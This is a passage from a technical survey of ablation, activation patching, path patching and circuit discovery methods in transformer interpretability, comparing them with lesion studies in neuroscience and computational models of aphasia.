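$$\Delta=\mathbb{E}\left[\mathcal{L}\big(M_A(X,a),\,M(X)\big)\right]$$

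where $\mathcal{L}$ is the distance between the altered prediction and the original one, averaged over prompts. Four choices of $a$ remove all information about the current prompt:

| Ablation | What replaces the component's output |
|---|---|
| Zero | Zero |
| Mean | The component's average output over many prompts |
| Resample | The component's output on another prompt, chosen at random |
| Optimal | The constant that makes $\Delta$ as small as possible |

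Different ways of removing a component can give opposite results. Suppose that a component outputs 1 on half of all prompts and −1 on the other half, and that the only later component that uses this output squares it. The model answers correctly when the square is 1 and guesses between two answers when it is 0.

| Ablation | Replacement | Square | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 0 | 50% |
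| Mean | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| Resample | 1 or −1 | 1 | 100% |
| Optimal | 1 or −1 | 1 | 100% |

Zero and mean ablation make the component look essential, while the other two methods show no effect from removing it. Both results are partly right, because the model works only if this component outputs a number other than zero, but 1 and −1 work equally well. The component therefore has to be present, even though it gives later parts of the model no information about the prompt.

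The choice of ablation method matters in real models too. Li and Janson ablated every attention head and MLP in GPT-2 small, one at a time, and tested the model on unfinished sentences with a missing name. If Mary and John visit a shop and John hands a drink to someone, for example, the model should supply "Mary". For the median component, optimal ablation did 33.0 per cent as much damage as mean ablation, 17.7 per cent as much as resample ablation and 11.1 per cent as much as zero ablation.

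The methods also rank components differently. Li and Janson compared the rankings with one based on a more careful replacement, the component's output on the same sentence with other names. The correlation with this reference ranking was 0.91 for optimal ablation and only 0.59 for zero ablation.

They also repeated the causal tracing of facts in GPT-2 XL, but hid the subject of the sentence with an optimised constant instead of the random noise that Meng and colleagues had used. At the last token, restoring attention layers 30 to 34 recovered 42.6 per cent of the lost probability, whereas with noise no group of five attention layers recovered more than 20.2 per cent. For groups centred on layers 15 to 23, the average recovery fell from 7.0 per cent with noise to 1.7 per cent with the constant. Changing the method of damage therefore gave a much sharper map for the same model and the same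 kind of facts.

Li and Janson argue that optimal ablation is the right measure of importance. The best constant carries no information about the prompt, so any extra damage from another replacement cannot come from lost information. Their reasoning is correct, but it defines importance as information about the prompt. A component that contributes the same useful value on every prompt is scored as unimportant, because the search for the best constant will restore that value. Optimal ablation also needs a separate search for each task. It measures how well the model could do without the component's information about the prompt, which may be much better than it would do with the component switched off.

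### States the model has never met

Ablating part of a neural network can cause a failure much like that of Gregory's howling radio. Training adjusts a model's weights to the combinations of activity that occur in ordinary runs, and an ablation can create a combination that never occurred. The model may then fail because its later components cannot handle the strange input, even if they could have managed without the missing information.

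Li and Janson call the loss of information deletion and the insertion of false information spoofing. For example, a model might rely entirely on one component to distinguish two equally common prompts. Without any information from that component, the model should give each answer a probability of one half, for a loss of $\log 2$, or about 0.69. If the experimenter instead inserts the component's output from the other prompt, the model gives the wrong answer a probability of one and the loss is infinite. The second result therefore greatly exaggerates what the model loses when the true information is missing.

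In that case the inserted value is at least one the model has produced before. Spoofing can also produce a contradiction, in which the replaced component indicates one prompt and all the others another. Choosing a typical value is not enough to avoid this. Li and Janson point out that a neuron's value can usually be predicted almost exactly from the values of other neurons in its layer, so nearly any replacement gives a combination the model has never produced.

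One remedy is to train the model with dropout, which switches off random units during training. Later components then learn to treat a zero as a missing unit. However, this produces a different model, and dropout encourages redundant copies of its functions, which makes them harder to locate.

Another remedy is to replace a component's output with something close to its normal output. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how GPT-2 small completes the sentence about Mary and John, a task they call indirect object identification. They found that zero ablation gave noisy results, perhaps because later components rely on the average output of earlier ones as a baseline. They therefore replaced each head's output with its average over sentences that had the same structure but three unrelated names. This removed only the information about which name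 a head was passing on, and kept the information that it was passing on a name.

The objection is a serious problem for a result that depends on a single kind of ablation, particularly zero ablation. It is weaker when several replacements that alter the model in different ways all cause the same specific failure, because strange input is then an unlikely explanation.

### Total effect, direct effect and self-repair

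The total effect of an ablation is the change in the model's output when every later component recomputes its own output from the altered stream. The direct effect is the change when the experimenter holds all the other components at their original values. Let $u$ be the direction in the final residual stream that raises the score of the correct token. If we ignore rescaling for the moment, the earlier equation for ablating a head gives

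$$\text{total}=u\cdot\left(-a_{\ell,h}+\Delta_{\text{later}}\right),\qquad \text{direct}=-\,u\cdot a_{\ell,h}$$

The direct and total effects of ablating a component differ by $u\cdot\Delta_{\text{later}}$, the change due to later components. When this change makes up for part of the loss, researchers call it self-repair. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of a head that adds 0.5 to the score of the correct token. Ablating the head lowers the score by only 0.2, so later changes must have restored the other 0.3.

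Wang and colleagues came across self-repair while checking whether they had found all the "name mover" heads in GPT-2 small. They had identified three near the end of the model, which attend to "Mary" and copy the name to the output. When they ablated all three at once, the model's preference for "Mary" over "John" should have collapsed, but it fell by only 5 per cent.

Other heads had taken over. Wang and colleagues called the eight with the largest direct effect after the ablation "backup name movers". Before the ablation, four of them already behaved much like name movers. Two copied both names equally, one favoured "John", and one seemed to follow the subjects of clauses. Some of the backups would therefore have been poor substitutes on their own.

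McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found something similar for factual recall. They tested a 7-billion-parameter model on 1,209 prompts that it answered correctly, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. For most prompts and layers, the total effect of an ablation was smaller than the direct effect, even though removing a layer takes away its own contribution and may also disrupt later layers. In one example, after they ablated attention layer 18, attention layer 20 contributed more to the answer than it had in the intact model.

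Layer 20's extra contribution was only part of the compensation. Late MLPs in this model normally lower the score of the leading answer, and they lowered it less when an earlier layer had contributed less to it. In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, the two changes together restored about 70 per cent of the lost score.

Wang and colleagues suspected that dropout had led to the backups in GPT-2 small, since a model trained with randomly missing units would benefit from backups. McGrath and colleagues found self-repair in a model trained without dropout, so dropout is not required for it, although it may still have contributed to the backups in GPT-2 small. They could only speculate about what else might lead a model to develop self-repair during training, when the damage it compensates for never occurs in normal use.

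Rushing and Nanda looked for self-repair outside these narrow tasks. They ablated individual heads in several families of models, in most cases on a million tokens of ordinary text. Many heads in the later layers showed some self-repair on average, but it was incomplete and very uneven. For a single head, changes later in the model might make up for nearly all of the loss on one token and none of it on another. Sometimes they made up for more than the loss, so the model did better without the head.

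Part of the effect does not involve any component taking over. Before a model computes its final scores, it divides the residual stream by a measure of the stream's size. Removing a head usually shrinks the stream, so the model divides by a smaller number and everything that remains counts for more. If $S$ and $S'$ are the sizes before and after the ablation, Rushing and Nanda show that for a head in the last layer

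$$\Delta\text{score}=\left(\frac{S}{S'}-1\right)\text{score}+\frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{direct}$$

Suppose the correct token's score is 10, the head contributed 0.5 of it, and $S/S'$ is 1.02. The score changes by $0.2-0.51=-0.31$, so a 2 per cent change in size hides more than a third of the head's contribution. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling may account for about 30 per cent of self-repair. For one head they examined closely, the stream shrank on every token they analysed after zero ablation and on 91 per cent of tokens after resample ablation, so the amount of apparent repair also depends on the kind of ablation.

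Some of the compensation that follows a component's removal may come from what layers already do in undamaged models. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared what neighbouring layers add to the residual stream in ordinary runs. In five of seven model families, each layer tended to cancel part of what the previous layer had added. The average cosine similarity between neighbouring layers' contributions was about −0.2, where −1 would mean exactly opposite directions. When the researchers changed the strength of one layer's contribution, the next layer adjusted the strength of its correction to match.

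This kind of cancellation would look like self-repair in an ablation experiment. Suppose one layer adds 1.0 to an answer's score and the next layer normally corrects this by subtracting 0.3. With the first layer removed, the second has nothing to correct, so the score falls by only 0.7, even though no backup has replaced the missing layer. McGrath's late MLPs fit this description better than they fit the idea of a replacement component taking over. But Patrawala and colleagues did not find this pattern in GPT-2, so it cannot explain the backup name movers there.

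### When a small drop misleads

The name movers supply most of the answer in an ordinary run, but an experimenter who had only the 5 per cent drop would probably conclude that they do little. McGrath and colleagues suggest that a model's more important components are more likely to be robust to ablation. If so, choosing components by the damage their removal causes could systematically miss some of the most important ones.

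Measuring both effects helps to separate the possibilities:

| Direct effect | Total effect | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Large | Large | The component supports the answer, and little makes up for its loss |
| Large | Small | The component supports the answer, but later changes make up for its loss |
| Small | Large | The component works through later ones, or its replacement value disrupted them |
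| Small | Small | The component does little here in an ordinary run |

The direct effect alone is not enough. In McGrath's model, removing an early layer had a large total effect but almost no direct effect, because early layers produce inputs for later ones and add little directly to the final scores. The last row of the table also needs care, because a backup that is nearly inactive in an ordinary run has small total and direct effects. An experimenter can discover what it can do only by ablating the name movers first.

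GPT-2 small ordinarily uses its name movers to find the name, but the backups can do much of this work when the name movers are removed. Neither group is necessary by itself, so a claim about what the model needs in order to find the name has to include both.

### Removing a part and restoring it

Ablation removes a component's activity from a normal run of the network, while causal tracing restores it in a corrupted run. The two methods can give different results, and *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains why.

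Suppose a model gives the right answer only if components $A$ and $B$ both send the right signal, an AND arrangement. Ablating either one makes the model fail. But in a corrupted run, where both signals are wrong, restoring only $A$ doesn't help because $B$ is still wrong. In an OR arrangement, either signal is enough, as with the parallel routes described earlier. Ablating $A$ alone then has no effect, but restoring it in a corrupted run brings back the right answer.

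| Arrangement | Ablate $A$ in a working run | Restore $A$ in a corrupted run |
|---|---|---|
| AND: the answer needs both $A$ and $B$ | The model fails | The model still fails |
| OR: either $A$ or $B$ is enough | The model still works | The model works again |
| Chain: $A$ feeds $B$, and $B$ gives the answer | The model fails | The model works again |

Ablating one component at a time therefore misses OR arrangements, and restoring one at a time misses AND arrangements. Ablation alone cannot distinguish AND from a simple chain, but restoration can, because restoring $A$ in a chain gives $B$ the right input again. Lesion studies of dreaming have no equivalent of the table's last column, because surgeons cannot restore normal activity to one region while the rest of the brain is still disrupted.

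Real components seldom behave like perfect switches, but the comparison helps explain earlier results. Meng and colleagues found that restoring one MLP had almost no effect while restoring ten together had a large one, which is expected if several MLPs each supply part of what is needed for the answer. An individual MLP may therefore contribute even if restoring it alone does almost nothing.

OR arrangements also make it harder to isolate a circuit, a set of components and connections that together perform a task. Wang and colleagues imagine a model with two identical circuits, either of which can perform the task. A researcher who finds only one and ablates everything else will see the task performed perfectly and may think the explanation is complete. Wang and colleagues therefore propose a stricter test, in which the researcher removes the same components from the proposed circuit and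 from the whole model and checks that both get worse by the same amount. In this example, removing all of the first circuit leaves nothing in the proposed circuit to perform the task, but the whole model still performs it using the second, so the explanation fails the test.

The circuit that "Interpretability in the Wild" proposes for GPT-2 small did not fully pass the paper's own tests. It contains 26 attention heads, including the backups, and with all other heads ablated it reaches 87 per cent of the whole model's preference for the right name. It also stayed close to the model when random sets of heads, or whole groups such as the name movers, were removed from both. But a search for the most damaging sets found gaps between circuit and model as large as 87 per cent of the original preference. A smaller circuit without the backups matched the intact model even more closely, with an error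 of 0.1 on a total of 3.56, compared with 0.46 for the full circuit. Good performance by an isolated circuit is therefore weak evidence that it includes everything the model uses.

### Artificial aphasias

Several groups have recently borrowed more directly from neurology. In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) adapted a standard brain-imaging test for 18 language models. In the original test, people read sentences and strings of made-up words, and the brain regions that respond more to the sentences count as part of the language network. The researchers selected the model units whose response to sentences most exceeded their response to made-up words. Ablating these units severely impaired the models on language tests, but ablating the same number of random units did not.

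Here activity evidence and ablation agree, and the random control makes their agreement more convincing, though the control may be too weak. Units chosen for their strong response to sentences are probably more active during a language test than random ones, so silencing them disturbs the network more, even if the number of units is the same. Random units matched for activity would be a fairer comparison.

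An ablation can also be hard to interpret because it damages everything. In *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment*, Cui, Sun and colleagues (2026) set to zero about 1 per cent of the parameters in several models, choosing parameters that mattered for English, Chinese and French alike. The models' activity then predicted the brain responses of people listening to a story less well, with the correlation falling by 60 per cent. But in one of these models, perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose from 6.75 to about 3.8 million, and a model that can no longer predict text will fail almost any test. Their lesions to parameters important for only one language are more informative, because they mainly weakened predictions for native speakers of that language.

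Other studies try to reproduce particular kinds of aphasia. In Broca's aphasia, speech is halting and its grammar breaks down, while in Wernicke's aphasia it is fluent but makes little sense. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Brains and Models*, used a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer has 64 small networks called experts and uses eight of them for each token. They identified the experts that mattered most for grammar or for meaning and reset their weights to random values instead of zeroing them, because injured brain tissue often stays active but works badly. According to the paper, damaging the grammar experts made the model's output resemble speech in Broca's aphasia, and damaging the meaning experts made it resemble speech in Wernicke's.

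The researchers then froze the damaged experts and retrained the others on everyday dialogue, which restored a good part of the lost ability. This resembles a patient's recovery more than self-repair does, because the surviving parts changed permanently. A follow-up by Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes*, added a comparison with random lesions of the same size. The targeted lesions produced more systematic, aphasia-like declines on a clinical test.

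Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, doubt that damaged language models resemble people with aphasia very closely. They removed between a quarter and all of the weights in individual parts of five models with about a billion parameters each, and scored 112,426 of the resulting outputs for 21 symptoms of aphasia. They scored 6,000 samples of human speech, most from people with aphasia, in the same way. Every symptom appeared in the models, and some lesions produced outputs more like one type of human aphasia than another. But the mixture of symptoms, and how often they occurred together, was largely unlike that of any human group. A study that only matched each output to the type of aphasia it most resembled would have missed this difference.

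Roll and colleagues also found that lesions to MLPs and to attention caused symptoms about equally often, in 59.4 and 56.8 per cent of responses respectively, but that the symptoms differed. MLP lesions led to more vague or off-topic answers, and attention lesions to more problems with fluency and the form of words. In a 7-billion-parameter model, removing part of any single layer produced no detectable symptoms, perhaps because larger models have more redundancy. They accept the objection about unfamiliar states and treat their lesions as a stress test, which does not reveal a part's normal function.

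The sharpest evidence on whether such lesions locate anything comes from *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026). Human experts had judged that many supposed aphasias in earlier work were just garbled machine output. The researchers therefore trained a classifier to distinguish several kinds of aphasic speech from normal speech and from such "scrambles", and used it to search for lesions in 11 models:

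1. They ablated each attention head alone while the model told the story of Cinderella or explained how to make a sandwich, and ranked the heads by how aphasic the answer became.
2. They ablated more and more heads in this order until the classifier gave the intended type a probability above one half.
3. They put back every head they could without losing the effect.

The search succeeded in 54 of 66 attempts. Ablating 101 heads reduced one model's fluent Cinderella story to "to tell a tale of Ct.. to tell me", although the model still answered that it knew the story.

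The researchers restored the ablated heads one at a time while the model read the prompt. For a median of 83 per cent of a lesion's heads, this ended the aphasia-like speech, but the classifier labelled only 13 per cent of the new answers as normal speech and 80 per cent as scrambles. If each head had supplied some part of normal language, one might have expected the speech to improve as the heads were restored. Removing one of three random directions from the damaged model's activity also ended the aphasia-like speech in at least 50 of the 54 cases, again mostly producing scrambles.

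The sensitivity to single heads was partly built in, because the third step of the search kept only heads necessary for the effect. The scrambles are stronger evidence. They suggest that the search found a narrow combination of damage that happened to produce human-like errors on one prompt, and that almost any further change removed the effect. On other prompts, lesions meant to imitate Broca's or Wernicke's aphasia produced the intended type in only one of 184 scored answers, though they harmed the models' language more generally.

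The lesions for the two types also overlapped heavily, sharing a median of 54 per cent of the heads in the smaller lesion. If ablating a head made speech more Broca-like, it usually made speech more Wernicke-like too. These results do not support the idea that the models keep grammar in one set of heads and meaning in another.

### A double dissociation without modules

Even two lesions with opposite effects would not have settled that question. In *Double dissociation without modularity* (1995), David Plaut analysed a small artificial network that he and Tim Shallice had built to read words aloud through their meaning. The network first converted a word's spelling into a pattern of features representing its meaning. A group of "clean-up" units then shifted this pattern towards the nearest familiar one, and the network used the result to produce the pronunciation.

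Damage to the network's connections between spelling and meaning impaired abstract words more than concrete ones, while severe damage to its clean-up units impaired concrete words more. Both results occurred even though the network used the same units for every word. A neurologist who saw two patients with these problems might well conclude that the brain has separate stores for abstract and concrete words, but the network had no such stores.

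The difference arose because concrete words were represented with more features of meaning, so the clean-up units could recover them more reliably from a degraded pattern. This protected concrete words when the damage came before those units, but it also made them more dependent on the units. The two sites did have different jobs, so the double dissociation was evidence of some specialisation, but the division of labour did not follow the categories in the test.

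Plaut also compared many lesions of the same size and location that differed only in which connections they removed. Their effects on the two kinds of words varied considerably, so two patients with equivalent damage could show opposite patterns by chance. This is a problem for any argument that rests on one or two striking cases. Researchers who ablate a language model can at least repeat the lesion with different random choices, as Roll and colleagues did.

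### Where localisation works best

The strongest case for localisation in a transformer comes from models designed to make functions easier to localise. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small models on computer code while forcing nearly all of their weights to be zero. Each neuron could then connect to only a few others, which made it harder for the model to spread a function across many parts.

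For each of several simple tasks, researchers looked for the smallest circuit that could still do the task when they replaced each component outside it with that component's average value. One task was to close a quotation with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In that circuit, one neuron in the first layer detected quotation marks, and another distinguished single marks from double ones. An attention head in a later layer used the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and the second's to copy its type to the end of the text.

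This circuit performed the task with the rest of the model ablated, and the model failed when the researchers removed the circuit's few connections. The circuit was therefore both sufficient and necessary, in the sense used here, for that task and with that kind of ablation. The researchers could also describe what each part did, which we can't learn from a lesion alone. If the model had had a backup route, as GPT-2 small does, removing the circuit should have reduced its performance much less.

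Ordinary models can also contain small circuits that do a task fairly well. Li and Janson divided GPT-2 small into 32,491 edges and found a circuit of 385 that came reasonably close to the full model's predictions on the task with Mary and John. But a circuit's measured performance depends on how the edges outside it are ablated. For circuits of 1,000 edges, the remaining error with optimal ablation was 62 per cent lower than with mean ablation and 88 per cent lower than with resample ablation.

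The sparse models had circuits about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well. But for a model of a given size, forcing more weights to zero made prediction worse, and the researchers had difficulty keeping circuits understandable in models with more than a few tens of millions of non-zero weights. The result shows that a transformer can confine a simple function to a few parts when training strictly limits its connections, which ordinary training does not do.

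## How to tell a destroyed component from a disconnected one

If ablating an attention head makes a model fail at a task, the head may have computed something the task needs, or it may only have passed on an earlier component's result. Cutting the head off from its input, or cutting later components off from its output, could make the model fail in the same way. Physiologists developed crossed lesions and toxins that spare passing fibres to deal with this problem in animals. Interpretability researchers can cut a single route, undo the cut and try another on the same prompt.

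If a model trained to forget something dangerous stops giving the answer, the knowledge may be gone, or it may be intact but disconnected from the output. In the second case, further training might reconnect it.

### Three kinds of damage with one result

A model with three components is enough to show the problem. Source A outputs $a=4$. Relay R copies what it receives, so $r=a$. Backup B outputs $b=0.75(a-r)$, which is zero as long as R's output matches A's. The model's answer is

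$$y=r+b=4+0=4$$

In the table below, anything that loses an input receives zero in its place.

| Damage | R's output | B's output | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| R ablated | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Edge from A to R cut | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Both edges out of R cut | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Only the edge from R to the answer cut | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| R ablated, B held at 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both edges out of A cut | 0 | 0 | 0 |
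| A ablated | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Ablating R, cutting its input, and cutting both its outputs each lower the answer from 4 to 3, so an experimenter who saw only the answer could not tell which had been done. The small drop also understates R's role. R supplies the whole answer in an intact run, but B makes up for three quarters of the loss, a simple case of self-repair. With B held at its normal output of 0, ablating R lowers the answer to 0.

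Cutting only the edge from R to the answer does more harm than cutting both of R's output edges, because B still receives a 4 from R and so doesn't respond.

Cutting both edges out of A makes the answer 0, just as ablating A would, but A still outputs 4. We can distinguish this pure disconnection from ablation only by checking A's own output.

Restoring part of the model can distinguish the three kinds of damage to R. Here, R counts as destroyed if it outputs 0 whatever its input.

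| Damage to R | Answer after feeding R a clean input of 4 | Answer after setting R's output to 4 |
|---|---|---|
| R destroyed | 3 | 4 |
| Edge from A to R cut | 4 | 4 |
| Both edges out of R cut | 3 | 3 |

Giving R a clean input restores the right answer if R was only cut off from A. If R was destroyed, a clean input doesn't help, but the rest of the model works normally after replacing R's output with a 4. If R's output edges are cut, neither repair helps.

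The test can still mislead if the damage extends beyond R. Suppose both edges out of A are cut and the experimenter feeds R a 4. R works, but B now receives 0 from A and 4 from R, so B outputs −3 and the answer is 1. The experimenter might conclude that R is damaged, but holding B at 0 gives the correct answer of 4.

### Cutting an edge in a shared stream

A surgeon can cut the fibres that run between two brain regions. No separate connection joins two components of a transformer, which communicate only through the residual stream. At a given position, component $j$ reads the sum of the embedding $r_0$ and the outputs $o_i$ of all the components before it:

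$$x_j=r_0+\sum_{i<j}o_i$$

To cut the edge from component $i$ to component $j$, a researcher changes only the copy of this sum that $j$ reads:

$$x_j^{\text{cut}}=x_j-o_i+\tilde o_i$$

Here $\tilde o_i$ is an uninformative value, such as component $i$'s output on another prompt. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) uses a constant learned during the search. All the other components still receive $o_i$.

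Ablating a component has the same effect on the rest of the model as cutting all its output edges, if both use the same replacement value. Cutting all its input edges can have a different effect, because the component still computes an output from the uninformative values that replace its inputs.

Every output stays in the sum, so every component has an edge to every later one. GPT-2 small, with 12 layers of 12 heads and one MLP each, therefore has the 32,491 edges that Li and Janson searched. Each head counts as three receivers because it reads the stream once for its query (what to look for), once for its keys (what each position offers as a match) and once for its values (what to carry over). Of the 32,491 edges, 31,320 lead into heads, 1,014 into MLPs and 157 to the final output.

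### Path patching

Cutting an edge isolates one step. To test longer routes, the team that found the name movers in GPT-2 small introduced path patching. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023) extended the method to any set of routes from input to output.

Take a model with two layers, $f_0$ and $f_1$, each of which adds its output to the stream. The input $x$ can reach the output by four paths. Giving each path its own copy of the input makes them visible:

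$$y=x_0+f_0(x_1)+f_1\big(x_2+f_0(x_3)\big)$$

In an ordinary run, all four copies of the input are the same. To test the claim that $f_1$ makes no use of what $f_0$ sends it, a researcher can replace only $x_3$ with a different input and check whether the output changes. Ablating $f_0$ would be a poor test because it would also remove $f_0(x_1)$, the layer's direct contribution to the output.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues applied the method to induction, the tendency to repeat a sequence that has already appeared. If "Nathan" occurs early in a text and "N" appears later, the model predicts "athan". In the standard explanation, one attention head records at each position which token came just before it. A second head, in a later layer, attends to a position whose previous token matches the current one and copies the token there.

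In a small model with two attention layers, the paths in this explanation accounted for only 28.2 per cent of what the two induction heads contributed. The figure rose to 73.5 per cent after adding paths from other first-layer heads, from slightly earlier tokens, and for a second behaviour of one induction head. An experimenter who only ablated the induction heads would have seen that they mattered and could easily have accepted the simple explanation.

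The choice of replacement input determines what the test can find. GPT-2 small usually continues "The organization estimates that 40-" with another number. The probability of a number fell from 88.1 to 82.5 per cent when Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues corrupted the input to one head with noise, but only to 88.0 per cent when they instead used activity from a prompt with a different number. The head therefore seems to help the model detect that there is a number, without affecting which number comes next.

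Path patching, like testing an isolated circuit, measures whether the chosen parts are sufficient, so it can miss redundant routes that the model also uses.

### Searching for the edges that matter

In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues automated the search for important edges. Their algorithm, ACDC, starts at the model's output and works back towards the input. At each component, it cuts one incoming edge at a time by replacing the activity that edge carries with activity from a corrupted prompt. If the model's predictions change by less than a set threshold, ACDC leaves the edge cut for the rest of the search.

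ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges in GPT-2 small on a task in which the model completes "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year. Earlier researchers had already found all 68 by hand. But the results on other tasks depended heavily on the type of corruption and the performance metric, and the search tended to miss components that work against the right answer.

When there are parallel routes, the result depends on the order of the search. If either of two edges is enough, the first one tested looks unimportant, so the algorithm removes it, and the second then looks essential. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, reran ACDC on the sentence about Mary and John, changing only the order in which it visited heads within a layer. The circuits had 353 edges on average, but only 174 edges appeared in every circuit, while 608 appeared in at least one. An edge's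 absence from a circuit is therefore weak evidence that the model does not use it.

### How a fact reaches the end of a sentence

Another kind of cut separates token positions instead of components. Only attention heads move information between positions, so blocking attention from one position to another closes the direct route between them. In a method called attention knockout, researchers set the relevant attention scores to minus infinity. If $s_{rk}$ is the score that position $r$ gives to position $k$, the attention weight on position $c$ is

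$$\alpha_{rc}=\frac{e^{s_{rc}}}{\sum_{k\le r}e^{s_{rk}}}$$

A knockout sets $s_{rc}=-\infty$, which makes this weight zero. The remaining weights must still sum to one, so the knockout also amplifies the other sources. If a head divides its attention 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 among three positions and an experimenter blocks the first, the weights on the other two rise to 0.75 and 0.25.

In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) used the method to find out how a fact reaches the final token. One of their prompts was "Beats Music is owned by", which the model completes with "Apple". They tested about 1,200 facts in each of two models, GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. Earlier work had used causal tracing to look for states that contain enough information to restore an answer, whereas this study looked at where that information moves.

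Blocking the last token's attention to the subject ("Beats Music") in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60 per cent. Blocking its attention to the other words lowered that probability by 35 to 45 per cent, with the greatest effect in earlier layers. Apparently, information about the kind of fact needed reaches the last token first, and the answer reaches it later from the subject.

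The subject knockout is a particularly clean disconnection because blocking the last token's attention cannot change the activity at the subject. Earlier positions in these models never receive information from later ones. Whatever information the model had computed about Beats Music was still there, but the last token could no longer access it directly in those layers.

Geva and colleagues also damaged the subject's representation. In an undamaged run, nearly half of the 50 words most strongly associated with the representation in later layers were related to the subject. Setting the output of ten successive early MLPs to zero at the subject's last token reduced this share by about 88 per cent. Doing the same to attention layers reduced it by less than 30 per cent. Early MLP damage therefore removes information about the subject, while the attention knockout leaves it in place but blocks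 its transfer.

Attention layers and MLPs may not have the same roles in every model. According to *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025), early attention layers contribute more than MLPs to factual recall at the subject's last token in Qwen-based models.

Knockouts can also miss a route, because blocking a later layer has little effect if the information has already reached the last token in an earlier one. Geva and colleagues therefore blocked nine neighbouring layers at a time in GPT-2 XL and five in GPT-J. This makes a missed route less likely but still possible, since information could cross outside the blocked range or travel through an intermediate token.

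Later researchers have added controls. *Deneb-Vritra* (2026), which examines how a model chooses between named options, also blocks other kinds of links in the same layers. If those cuts did as much damage, the original result would be weak evidence that the chosen link matters in particular. *Cultural Binding Heads in Language Models* (2026) compares an item's links to its associated cultural identity with its links to another identity. *Direct or Mediated?* (2026) distinguishes a direct route from a relay in models that process sound by blocking the paths from the audio to the answer, from the audio to the written prompt, and from the prompt to the answer.

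### A test procedure

The same steps can be applied to any component whose ablation seems to matter:

1. Ablate the component with several kinds of replacement. In *Circuit Condensation* (2026), circuits for completing code documentation worked when the cut edges carried activity from a corrupted prompt. With average values instead, two of them scored zero, while a third still scored 0.92.

2. Cut the component's edges one at a time, then together. Single cuts often show nothing. The same paper reports that no edge mattered by itself in the typical circuit for the sentence about Mary and John. Even after extra training to make the model rely on fewer edges, only 15 per cent did.

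3. Check whether the component still carries the information, in what it receives and in what it sends. If the information is already in the input, the component may only be passing it on. The model may also ignore what the component carries. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026), probes could read how deeply brackets were nested, but removing that information from the residual stream barely changed the models' behaviour.

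4. Restore the component's input to its value in a normal run, and leave the rest of the damage in place. If the behaviour returns, the component still works.

5. Restore the component's output in the same way. This shows whether the later parts of the model can still use it.

6. Repeat the ablation with likely backups held at their normal outputs. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) introduces a method for finding them.

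7. Ablate random components of the same number and in the same layers. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) compares each group of ablated heads with five random groups matched in this way.

| Result | Conclusion it permits |
|---|---|
| Random components do as much damage | The test has found no special role for this component |
| Only one kind of replacement does damage | The replacement value may be causing the failure |
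| No single cut matters, but several together do | The model has parallel routes, or the edges interact |
| Restoring the input brings the behaviour back | The component works and was cut off from its source |
| Restoring the input fails, but restoring the output works | The component no longer does its own part |
| The component carries the information, but neither repair works | The break is in its output edges or further on |
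| Ablation matters much more with backups held fixed | The component contributes, and backups normally hide its loss |

These conclusions assume that the rest of the model is behaving roughly as usual, which is often untrue. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, measured how much the effect of removing a component's output can differ from the effect of restoring it. Replacing the output of one name mover head in a normal run of GPT-2 small lowered the preference for "Mary" by 0.29. Restoring the same head in a corrupted run raised it by 2.58. The toy model has no such gap because it is linear. Removing R from a normal run lowers the result by 1, and restoring it in a run where A outputs 0 raises the result by 1.

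The difference was reversed for heads that detect a repeated name. Restoring one of these heads alone had almost no effect, as in the AND arrangement described earlier. A failed repair is therefore weak evidence that a component is unimportant.

More damage can cause a smaller loss. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues ablated the 26 heads of the proposed name circuit, the preference for the right name fell by 4.75, but ablating all 144 heads in the model lowered it by only 3.68. The heads outside the circuit help when the circuit is intact, but shift the preference towards the wrong name when it is gone. Ablating only the circuit therefore measures the loss of its contribution together with the misdirected activity of the remaining heads.

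A circuit that passes a test of necessity may still not be specific to its task. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) reports that circuits made of whole components overlapped heavily between tasks, and that ablating one task's circuit impaired performance on other tasks as much as on that task. Random controls on a single task would not reveal this, so the procedure also needs to measure the effects of ablation on other tasks.

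### Routes the intact model does not use

A successful repair can be misleading too. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that activation patching can restore a behaviour through a route that is inactive in ordinary runs. They illustrated this with a network that has three hidden units and simply outputs its input:

$$h=(x,\,0,\,x),\qquad y=0\cdot h_1+2h_2+h_3=x$$

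The first unit varies with the input but has no connection to the output. The second is connected to the output but is always zero, so it is dormant. The third alone determines the output.

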